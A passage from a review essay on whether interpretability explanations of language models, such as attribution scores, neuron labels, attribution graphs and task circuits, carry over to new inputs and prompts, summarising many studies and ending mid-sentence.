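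But there was no noticeable drop on Java with deeper nesting. In code that people write, local context may be enough to identify the right bracket without precise counting. An unfamiliar input therefore does not always make an explanation worse. It seems to matter more whether the input requires something the explanation left out. These models were small, and Friedman and colleagues suspect that simplifying several parts at once would cause larger discrepancies.

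### A neuron whose meaning depended on the dataset

The choice of data can also change what a part of a model appears to do. A popular way to find out what a neuron represents is to look for the sentences that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) applied this method to neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with dates. Those from a collection of novels described characters taking out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie.

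A researcher who saw only one of the datasets could have interpreted it clearly and confidently. Testing the first interpretation on more Quora questions about songs would probably have confirmed it.

Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Bolukbasi and colleagues had people look for patterns in the ten top sentences for each of 25 random neurons, using four datasets. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the datasets. Random combinations of neurons produced patterns at a similar rate, 82%, so a clear pattern was not evidence that a single neuron was a meaningful unit.

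They suggest three causes. First, the datasets occupy different parts of the space in which BERT represents sentences, so the sentences furthest in one direction have different subjects in each dataset. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so a neuron's top ten sentences often come from the same small group and have a lot in common whatever the neuron does. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns; one annotator reported 1.6 patterns per set and another 0.56.

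Some meanings did hold across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation increased. Within a single dataset, this was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. It was true in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets, which would have exposed the mistake about neuron 221 immediately.

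### Using a mechanism to predict mistakes

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) report a much more encouraging result in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. Knowing how a language model solves a task on familiar prompts helped them predict whether it would answer correctly on unfamiliar ones. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters.

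One of their five tasks asks whether the price of an item lies between two given amounts. Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, has four steps:

1. Start from an algorithm that earlier research found in the model. Here the model compares the price with each of the two limits and answers "yes" if it lies between them.
2. Find where the model stores an intermediate result, such as the outcome of a comparison. To do this, search for a part of its internal activity that changes the answer in the way the algorithm predicts when one copies it from one prompt into another.
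3. Give the model a new kind of prompt, for example with prices in lira instead of dollars. Copy the stored result from this prompt into several ordinary prompts whose answers are already known.
4. Count how often the model then gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. If it usually does, predict that its answer to the new prompt is correct.

The idea is that a properly computed intermediate result should also work in other prompts. If it doesn't, the model has probably failed to carry out its usual method on the new prompt, and its answer is more likely to be wrong.

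The other tasks were completing a sentence with the right person's name, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions and following an instruction. Huang and colleagues changed each task in two ways, such as adding typing errors or translating names, and chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy. They measured success by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC-ROC of 0.5.

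The table compares counterfactual simulation with two alternatives on four of the ten changes. One is the model's confidence in its answer, and the table gives the best of four versions of this measure. The other is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt.

| Change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
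|---|---|---|---|
| Price question with another currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Name completion with names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Factual recall with different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions with distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Across all tasks, counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods, and it was the best method for eight of the ten changes in distribution. On the name task, the probe's score fell from 0.82 on familiar prompts to 0.44 on rephrased ones, which is worse than guessing. Many parts of the model's activity predicted correct answers on familiar prompts, but few still did on the changed ones, and those few were largely the parts that caused the answers.

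The method works best when researchers know the mechanism well. On ordinary exam questions, confidence did slightly better than the method, at 0.81 against 0.79. Huang and colleagues think this is because the questions cover subjects from law to algebra, and the known mechanism describes little more than how the model picks an option. The method's score also depends on how outputs are compared. A simpler comparison gave only 0.62 for the price question in another currency.

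### Why both results can be right

Friedman and colleagues found explanations that failed on new inputs, while Huang and colleagues used explanations successfully on new inputs. These results are compatible because the two groups used their explanations differently. Friedman and colleagues expected a simplified model to give the same outputs as the original on every input. Huang and colleagues ran the model on each new prompt to check whether the usual mechanism operated, and if it didn't, they treated that as a sign that the answer was wrong.

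They also predicted only that an answer was probably wrong, which is much less than predicting what the answer will be. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) suggests why the harder prediction may fail. It tested circuits, which are small parts of a network's computation that researchers think produce a behaviour. Most of the circuits reproduced the model's correct answers but not its errors. An explanation of how a model gets answers right may therefore show when it has gone wrong, but not what it does instead.

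The changes to the inputs also differed. Huang and colleagues kept the task the same and altered details that should not matter, such as the currency. Deeper nesting or a new programming language can instead require abilities that familiar inputs hardly use. A crafted sentence could be unfamiliar in either way. For example, replacing "film" with "movie" in a review is like changing the currency, but adding sarcasm changes what a classifier has to do.

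Someone with a single crafted prompt can apply counterfactual simulation to it directly, even if it does not resemble the earlier ones. But the method requires access to the model's internal activity, a known algorithm for the task and a set of ordinary prompts to copy that activity into, so it would be of little use for a sentence that does not belong to a well-studied task.

### Clues that are not causes

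In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) question whether an explanation has to identify causes to predict behaviour. They trained 270 small models to judge whether sequences of brackets were valid. In the training data, every sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also correctly nested, so a model could succeed by either counting brackets or checking the nesting. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on data like the training data. The researchers then tested them on sequences like "())(", which has equal numbers but incorrect nesting, to see which rule each model followed.

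Most models clearly followed one rule or the other, but a few with only one layer accepted any new sequence that began with an opening bracket. They can't have been using this rule on familiar data, where it would have accepted half of the invalid sequences. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues think it was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it, but only on the kind of data they were trained on. If so, even a perfect account of which rule produced the outputs on familiar data would have missed the leftover rule.

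For the other models, internal activity on familiar data did help predict behavior on new data. Some attention heads treated brackets differently depending on whether they broke the nesting rule, and models with such heads usually went on to apply that rule to the new sequences. But when the researchers disabled the heads, they found that some had been making the model less likely to follow the rule. The heads were a sign that the model had learned about nesting, but they were not how it applied the rule. The effect of disabling a head on familiar data was also only weakly related to the effect on new data.

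This partly conflicts with the conclusion of Huang and colleagues that causal features are the most reliable, but the settings differ. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found their clues by comparing hundreds of models whose behaviour on new data they could measure. Someone with only one model could not establish such a correlation, and would find it harder to tell a real clue from a coincidence. The results on disabling heads are a reason for caution about both approaches, because an experiment that identifies a cause on familiar data may not identify the cause on new data.

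### Attribution scores on unfamiliar text

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, ran a similar test of attribution scores for text classifiers. They trained a BERT classifier on each of six sets of reviews, then tested each classifier on the kind of review it was trained on and on two other kinds. For every prediction, they scored the words with five methods and hid the highest-scoring ones. If the scores are faithful, hiding these words should sharply reduce the classifier's confidence in its answer. They expected smaller reductions on unfamiliar reviews.

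Instead, the falls in confidence were often larger. The table shows results for a classifier trained on reviews from Yelp, a site for rating local businesses. Higher numbers mean larger falls. DeepLift compares the network's activity with its activity on a baseline input, and scaled attention multiplies a word's attention by its gradient.

| Test reviews | Random words | DeepLift | Scaled attention |
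|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews (familiar) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Full film reviews | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

As the text became less familiar, hiding the words DeepLift ranked as important lowered the classifier's confidence more, but so did hiding random words, and DeepLift's lead stayed at 0.04. The larger drops make DeepLift's scores appear more faithful, but the classifier was probably just easier to disturb on unfamiliar text. For a classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of groceries, three of the five methods did no better than random words.

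Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend trusting a method on unfamiliar text only if it clearly beats random scores there. By this standard, scaled attention remained faithful in all their tests, and its lead was larger on full film reviews than on Yelp. So whether attribution scores get worse when the distribution changes depends on the method. Basu and Chakraborty also found large differences between methods. When they deleted words, most of the explanations that did worse than chance came from gradient methods, which often scored words like "the" at the start of a sentence highest.

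Both experiments hid or deleted words, so they too have the problem that the altered texts are themselves unnatural. They also measure whether a method can explain an unfamiliar text when applied to that text. They did not test whether an explanation of a familiar review predicts the classifier's behaviour on an unfamiliar one, which is a harder question.

### Adjusting the explanation to new data

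Many recent explanations of large language models describe what a model is doing in terms of *features*, which are directions in its internal activity. A tool such as a sparse autoencoder learns a long list, or dictionary, of features and describes the activity on any input as a combination of a few of them. Researchers give the features names such as "song titles". The tool learns its list from a particular body of text, so the choice of text affects the explanation before anyone picks an input to explain.

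Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, study what happens when the model then reads a different kind of text. On any body of text, most of a model's activity lies along relatively few directions. With new text, such as text in another language, these directions can rotate away from the ones the dictionary covers. Lim and colleagues measure the mismatch by

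$$\Delta=\lVert \Pi_{\text{new}}-\Pi_{\text{dict}}\rVert_F,$$

where $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ projects onto the directions that the model uses most on the new text, $\Pi_{\text{dict}}$ projects onto the main directions of the dictionary, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They prove that the amount of activity the dictionary misses, beyond what any dictionary of the same size would miss, grows in proportion to $\Delta^2$, up to constants that depend on the new text.

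In the simplest case, the dictionary has one direction and all the activity on the new text lies along another, at an angle $\theta$ to it. Then $\Delta=\sqrt{2}\sin\theta$, and the dictionary misses a share $\sin^2\theta$ of the activity's squared size. A rotation of 10 degrees loses 3%, and one of 30 degrees loses 25%. A small change in the data may therefore do little harm.

Lim and colleagues' remedy is to rotate the dictionary to match the new directions and then refit it to the model's activity on the new text. This requires no labels and no further training of the model. In tests on several language models, the adjusted dictionaries were at least as faithful as dictionaries retrained on the new text. But the adjustment changes each feature's direction, and the researchers acknowledge that the feature's meaning may change with it. Anyone who named a feature based on the original text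 would have to check that the name still fits.

The adjustment also requires a sample of the new text, because one input is not enough to show which directions the model mostly uses. A researcher who has written a single strange prompt would first have to decide what kind of text it represents and collect more text of that kind.

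## Does a mechanism traced on one prompt recur on others?

Much recent research on language models explains one answer to one prompt by tracing the computation that produced it. A trace is far more detailed than attribution scores because it covers the steps inside the model as well as the words of the input. Researchers usually write or choose the prompt, and they want to conclude that the model handles similar prompts in the same way. Several groups have tested this by tracing many prompts and comparing the results.

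### From one prompt to an attribution graph

A language model predicts the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier in the text, and its *MLP blocks*, which are large groups of artificial neurons, process the information at each position. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic replaced the neurons with features that are easier to interpret, then traced how the features affected one another on a given prompt. They call the resulting diagram an *attribution graph*.

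Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". Building the graph takes five steps:

1. Train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a tool that learns a dictionary of features whose combined output imitates the MLP blocks. The one for Haiku has 30 million features, of which a few hundred are active at any token.
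2. Run the model on the prompt, and record which features are active and where each attention head takes its information from.
3. Replace the MLP blocks with the features, hold the attention patterns fixed, and add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the model's activity. On this prompt, the altered model now gives exactly the same output as the original.
4. Compute how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the output.
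5. Remove the features and connections with little influence on the output. The default setting keeps about a tenth of the features and explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

The fourth step is simple because, with attention fixed, the contributions to a feature just add up. The contribution of an earlier feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. A feature with an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 2.

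Lindsey and colleagues then grouped related features by hand. In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Because the graph describes the altered model, they checked it by intervening in the original. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

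### What the graph leaves out

The attention patterns and error terms come from one prompt, so the altered model is certain to match the original only on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the altered model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and diverges farther away. Linear surrogates have the same limitation. Without prompt-specific corrections, the best replacement for a smaller 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of a varied set of prompts.

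Fixing the attention patterns also leaves part of the mechanism unexplained. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promoted this answer, but not why the model took information from that word. Similarly, when Haiku correctly chose option B in a question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

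Unusual prompts can be harder still to trace. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt that asked for malicious software in scrambled words with random capitals. Haiku refused, but they could not trace the source of the refusal because almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term. They were not surprised, since the prompt was far from typical text and the transcoder was likely to imitate the model badly on it. People who craft strange prompts to study a model should expect the same difficulty.

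Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. They call these cases "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in some context. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but can't guarantee it. For instance, in about half of the poems they investigated, they found that Haiku activates features for a rhyming word before it starts the line that will end with that word. In the rest, Haiku may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may lack features for the word.

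Other mechanisms recurred in surprising places. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in academic citations, a table of astronomical measurements and a table of business costs. One citation gave volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is strong evidence of recurrence because they confirmed the feature's effect by intervening in the new context too.

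Comparing graphs can also make two mechanisms look more different than they are. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three graphs after pruning. They also point out that two different features may have the same function, so the generalisation they detect is a lower bound.

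### Connections that do not depend on the prompt

A transcoder also allows a more general description, because part of the connection between two features is the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this part a *virtual weight* and compute it directly from the transcoder's weights. In principle, one could map all the connections without tracing any prompts.

The difficulty is *interference*. Millions of features share the same channels inside the model, so nearly every pair is connected, even pairs that are never active together. Connections between such pairs can be large without ever affecting an output. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, and many led to features with no clear relation to games.

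Their partial remedy gives more weight to connections between features that are often active together. If $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$, and $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their activities, the adjusted weight is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij},$$

where the averages run over a large sample of text. A pair that is never active together gets an adjusted weight of zero. For the game feature, this removed many of the unrelated connections. But the result now depends on the sample of text, much as SHAP scores depend on the background data.

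The adjustment also misses connections through which one feature suppresses another. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features that make the model decline to answer. If the suppression always works, the two kinds of feature are never active together, and the adjusted weight is zero even though the connection matters.

The approach worked best for addition. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten. Most of the remaining connections made sense, and together they formed a more general version of the graph for 36+59. For most other tasks nobody can list every possible input, so it is much harder to know which features to keep.

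### Averaging over many prompts

The usual alternative to studying a single prompt is to study a task. The standard example is *indirect object identification*, in which the model names the person who received a gift. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary".

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the common procedure for finding a circuit. Researchers collect many such prompts and, for each one, score every connection between the model's components by how much it affects the answer. They then average each connection's scores over the prompts. The circuit is the smallest set of high-scoring connections that still does the task well.

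To measure how well the circuit does the task, they replace the activity of everything outside it with activity from prompts that have a different answer. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the model's average preference for the right answer over a particular wrong one. It is $m(G)$ for the full model, $m(C)$ when only the circuit works normally, and $m(\varnothing)$ when no part of the model does. If these are 4, 3.2 and 0, the faithfulness is 0.8. Researchers generally want a faithfulness of at least 0.8.

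Averaging across prompts makes the circuit depend less on the quirks of any one of them. But the procedure always returns a single circuit, so it cannot show whether the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts.

### Three thousand sentences about gifts

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt instead. They wrote 15 versions of the gift sentence, put the two names in either order, and made 100 examples of each combination, for 3,000 prompts in total. In each of three small models, they traced every prompt the model answered correctly.

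The method starts from the attention heads that most directly promote the right name. For each head, it looks for a few *signals*, or directions in the model's activity. Removing these signals would stop the head from taking information from the word it used. The method then repeats the search on the components that sent the signals. The circuit consists of the components, the connections between them and the signals those connections carry.

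Franco and colleagues compared circuits by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 100 parts each and share 50, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. No model had one circuit for the whole task, but the circuits fell into groups.

In GPT-2 Small, the circuits grouped by name order. Sentences that mentioned the recipient first had one type of circuit, and those that mentioned the giver first had another. Pythia-160M is similar in size and design, but its circuits grouped by wording, and name order had little apparent effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the three, the circuits separated only weakly by name order. Its circuits for a single sentence type were hardly more alike than circuits from the dataset as a whole.

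Suppose a researcher traces a circuit on one prompt in GPT-2. The circuit still fits if she changes "working at" to "commuting to", but swapping the order of the names would give her a different one. In Pythia, she would probably find that the wording changes the circuit and the name order does not. The graph from the first prompt does not show which change will matter.

The signals suggest why GPT-2 has two mechanisms. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads attach a signal to "Kelly" that an automatic labelling procedure describes as "second item in a parallel pair". A later head uses this signal to find the name and copies it to the output. In sentences that mention the recipient first, this signal would pick out the wrong person, and the same later head instead finds the name using very different, more general signals about repeated structures.

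Franco and colleagues found the clearest groups of circuits when their comparison included the signals. The groups were weaker when they compared circuits only by their components, or by the connections between them, so a list of components would hide much of the difference between circuits.

The account of GPT-2's two mechanisms is less certain than the groups themselves, because it relies on labels written by a language model, while the groups come from comparing the circuits directly. The labels fitted the relevant text significantly better than random text for only 63% of GPT-2's signals, 50% of Pythia's and 31% of Gemma's.

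Franco and colleagues suggest choosing a *representative circuit* for each group, the one most similar on average to the group's other circuits. This is a useful compromise between using one circuit per task and one per prompt, but finding the groups requires tracing many prompts first.

### Does a circuit work on another version of the task?

Two circuits can differ in their parts and still explain the same behaviour, so Rai and colleagues tested more directly whether circuits transfer between versions of a task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter. For each variant, they found a circuit using 600 prompts and checked whether it was as faithful on another variant as that variant's own circuit. They counted a transfer as failed only when the shortfall in faithfulness was larger than the estimated noise.

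Besides the gift task and addition, the study included a task about the contents of boxes and one about repeating sequences. The table gives the results for all 136 pairs of variants, in up to three models per task.

| Task | Transferred both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift recipient | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Contents of boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeating sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
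| **All** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

One-way transfer can mean that one mechanism includes the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but one for adding two did not work for adding three. Rai and colleagues note that one-way transfer can also mean that two different mechanisms partly overlap. The seven pairs that transferred in neither direction are the best evidence of separate mechanisms.

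In the box task, a circuit can be much less faithful on some prompts than on others, even though a person would probably say that they all ask the same question. A prompt might say that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, then ask what box D contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. The circuits for different positions also shared fewer connections as the positions moved apart, with a similarity of 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and eighth.

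The overall proportions depend heavily on the box task, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. Among the other 35 pairs, 15 transferred both ways, 16 one way and 4 neither way. The circuits for repeating sequences always transferred. A circuit's chance of working on the next version of a task varies a great deal with the task and the change, so about one in three should not be treated as a general estimate.

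### One circuit from two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues tested whether a high faithfulness score shows that a model solves all the prompts in a dataset in the same way. They mixed two unrelated tasks, addition and identifying the contents of boxes, and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
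| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two separate circuits were almost useless on each other's task, but the mixed one did well on both. It mostly combined connections from the other two and was not a common mechanism. Of its connections, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. Someone who did not know that the dataset was a mixture could have mistaken the mixed circuit for one general mechanism.

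Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts by their connection scores before averaging, then finding a circuit for each group. They tried this on the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. The grouping mostly separated the two variants in all seven pairs, and in four pairs each new circuit clearly covered one variant. For pairs with less distinct mechanisms, the groups were not consistently better than random ones.

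### Large components and single neurons

Whether a circuit recurs also depends on the size of its parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks with circuits made of single neurons. It used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, the gift task and science exam questions.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of parts with the highest scores as that prompt's circuit $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ consisted of the parts that appeared for at least half the prompts. They then measured reuse, the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

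$$\text{reuse}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

For heads and MLP blocks, the median reuse across models and tasks was 88.6%, so most of what someone finds by tracing a single prompt at this level will recur on other prompts for the same task. But it will also recur on prompts for other tasks. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit did.

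MLP blocks account for much of this. They made up more than 93% of the circuits in the two Gemma 2 models. A block contains thousands of neurons and may take part in almost everything the model does, so knowing that it matters for addition tells us little about how the model adds.

Neurons had the opposite problem, with a median reuse of only 3.9%. Disabling the few that did recur damaged their own task far more than disabling another task's neurons did, which shows that they were specific to that task. But they make up so little of any one prompt's circuit that someone who traced a single prompt could not easily identify them.

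The 88.6% also depends on how reuse is defined and how components are scored. When Li and Subramani counted only components that appeared for every prompt, reuse averaged over models and tasks fell to 38.5%. A second scoring method gave a median of 78.4%. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average similarity of only 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56. If two research groups publish different circuits for similar prompts, the difference may come from their methods and not from the model.

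### Is the variation real?

Even with a single method, two prompts can appear to have different circuits because tracing one prompt is unreliable. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) provides good evidence of this in GPT-2 Small. An averaged circuit for the gift task, using 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, recovered about 65% of the model's performance. Circuits of the same size for single prompts recovered less than half on average, even though each covered only one sentence.

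Wu and Barez blame noise in the gradients used for scoring and a method that scores each connection separately, when some matter only in combination. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise. In one case, the circuit they found for a sentence failed to reproduce the model's answer to it, but the circuits for its paraphrases succeeded. A researcher who compared only the parts of those circuits might have concluded that rewording changes the mechanism.

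Their solution is to produce many candidate circuits and keep the best. They tested it on questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions that is much more varied than the gift task. They score a circuit $C$ for a question $q$ by

$$1-\min\left(\left|\frac{L(M(q))-L(C(q))}{L(M(q))-L(M(q'))}\right|,\,1\right),$$

where $L$ measures performance, $M$ is the full model, and $q'$ is an altered question that lacks the key information. A perfect match scores 1. A circuit scores 0 if its error is at least as large as the difference that the missing information makes. With only 1.3% of the model's connections, the best circuits scored about 0.6 on average. On astronomy questions, the standard method needed about 26% of the connections just to beat random choices.

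A small circuit can therefore explain a single answer fairly well, even for a complicated question. But choosing the best of many candidate circuits for one question does not show that it works on other questions, or that no other small circuit would do as well. The success of the paraphrases' circuits is more relevant to whether mechanisms recur. It suggests that some mechanisms survive rewording better than a comparison of their parts would indicate.

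Noise can't explain all the variation between prompts, though. Random errors would not have made GPT-2's circuits fall into groups by the order of the names, and averaging over 600 prompts should have removed most of the noise from the circuits that Rai and colleagues compared.

### Features that keep their role

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) used extra prompts to find out what each feature in a graph does. They traced the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B and got a graph with 1,182 features. A language model then wrote a few related prompts, such as one stating that Austin is the capital city of Texas, and the researchers recorded how every feature responded to each.

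One feature was most active at the word "is" in the Dallas prompt, so a researcher who had only that prompt might think it detected "is". On the other prompts it was active at "is", "the" and "as", just before the word "capital". Its role is evidently to promote the word "capital", and this effect stayed the same across prompts even though the word that activated the feature changed.

Simple rules then sorted 458 of the features into eight groups with names like "Texas" and "Say (Austin)". To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo repeated the procedure for cities in all 50 states. They suppressed the groups for one state, activated those for another, and checked whether the answer changed to the second state's capital. It did for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs. The same swap worked for 0.7% of pairs with random features and 4.2% with the most influential features, although the most influential features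 had as much total influence in the graph as the groups.

The same rules, applied unchanged to three other kinds of question, succeeded 77.8% of the time for the author of a book in which a character appears and 41.7% for the founder of the company behind a product, but only 18.9% for a painter's first name. These figures count the best result from several combinations of groups and strengths. With one fixed setting, the success rate fell to 31.4% for capitals and 6.7% for authors. The random features were also tried at several strengths, so trying several settings does not by itself explain the gap between them and the named groups.

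Birardi and Paulo found that roles such as "the state" and "the capital" recur across many prompts with the same structure, but they traced a new graph for every city, so their results do not show that one graph is enough. *Circuit Tracing* had warned that different features may fill the same role on different prompts. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also found a stable core of features across prompts about the same concept, with the most predictive ones concentrated in the early layers.

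### Sums in figures and in words

If mechanisms carry over only sometimes, it would help to know whether one has carried over to a particular prompt. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,000 arithmetic problems and 13 models. Each problem was written in digits, as in "44 + 22 =", and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each model and format, they found the 1% of neurons that contributed most to the answers.

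| Format | Median accuracy | Similarity to the circuit for figures |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

A similarity of 0.145 means that the English circuit shares about a quarter of its neurons with the circuit for figures, compared with 1% for two random selections. Models that shared more neurons between the two formats also tended to be more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, but the Italian correlation is not statistically significant with only 13 models.

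The circuit also helped to predict which individual problems a model would get right. De Varda and colleagues measured how much the neurons from the circuit for numerals contributed to the model's answer on each problem in words. Answers were almost always wrong when these neurons contributed little and more likely to be right when they contributed a lot, though the model could still go wrong in other ways. Huang and colleagues also used a known mechanism to predict whether a model would answer changed prompts correctly.

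The prediction can be made without knowing the correct answers, and on Llama-3.1-8B it did at least as well as probes trained to recognise correct answers. But a simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, did about as well in English and clearly better in Spanish and Italian. The circuit still added some information beyond that uncertainty. De Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of why the method works, and that shared neurons do not prove that two formats use the same algorithm.

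The method also depends on finding the circuit with problems the model can solve. When the models got sums written in digits wrong, the circuits found on those sums did not predict success in other formats. A prompt chosen because the model fails on it is therefore the wrong kind of example for making such predictions.

### Which level of description carries over best?

A large dictionary can make features too specific to serve as a compromise between whole components, which recur almost everywhere, and neurons, which seldom recur. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. Li and Subramani have preliminary evidence that circuits made of features do not combine the consistency of components with the specificity of neurons.

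*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, a later version of the work by Franco and colleagues, reports that models reuse components for the gift task in different languages, but the signals between those components are often specific to one language. Across four languages, circuits were more similar for more closely related languages.

The best candidate at present for an explanation that carries over to other prompts is a description of what groups of features do, such as "the model finds the state, then its capital". It is specific enough to predict the effect of an intervention, and it still holds when other features fill the same roles. The main risk is that people have to define the groups, either by hand or by writing the grouping rules, and vague enough groups will seem to recur everywhere. The groups therefore need the kind of test Birardi and Paulo used,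 in which changing a group has to change the answer in the predicted way.

Even this level of description has so far held mainly across similar prompts. A researcher who has traced the Dallas prompt has good reason to expect the same steps when Oakland replaces Dallas in the sentence. She has much less reason to expect them if the question is worded in a different order, asks about a later item in a list, or spells out its numbers.

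## How can one example be turned into a tested claim?

A researcher who expects the steps she traced for Dallas to recur for Oakland can simply try Oakland. She can test what she infers from any other single explanation in the same way, as long as she first writes down exactly what she expects. A film-review classifier makes a simple example. Suppose it gives "The film is not boring." a probability of 0.91 of being positive, and SHAP gives "not" by far the highest score. (The figures in this example are invented.)

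### Stating a claim that could fail

A testable claim specifies a change, an effect and a set of sentences. The claim that the classifier understands negation is too vague to test. The researcher might instead claim that when "not" comes directly before an unfavourable adjective in a film review, removing "not" lowers the probability of a positive label by at least 0.2 in at least 90% of cases.

Before she runs anything, she should also decide what would refute the claim. Otherwise she could easily dismiss failures as odd sentences, or decide afterwards that a drop of 0.1 was enough. She might count the claim as refuted if the whole 95% confidence interval for the rate lies below 90%.

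She then picks 200 suitable sentences at random from held-out reviews, makes a copy of each without "not", and runs the classifier on all 400. Removing "not" usually leaves a natural sentence, so this test mostly avoids the broken text that many attribution methods create. Suppose the probability falls by at least 0.2 in 164 of the 200 pairs, or 82%. With $\hat p$ for this rate and $n$ for the number of pairs, the approximate 95% interval is

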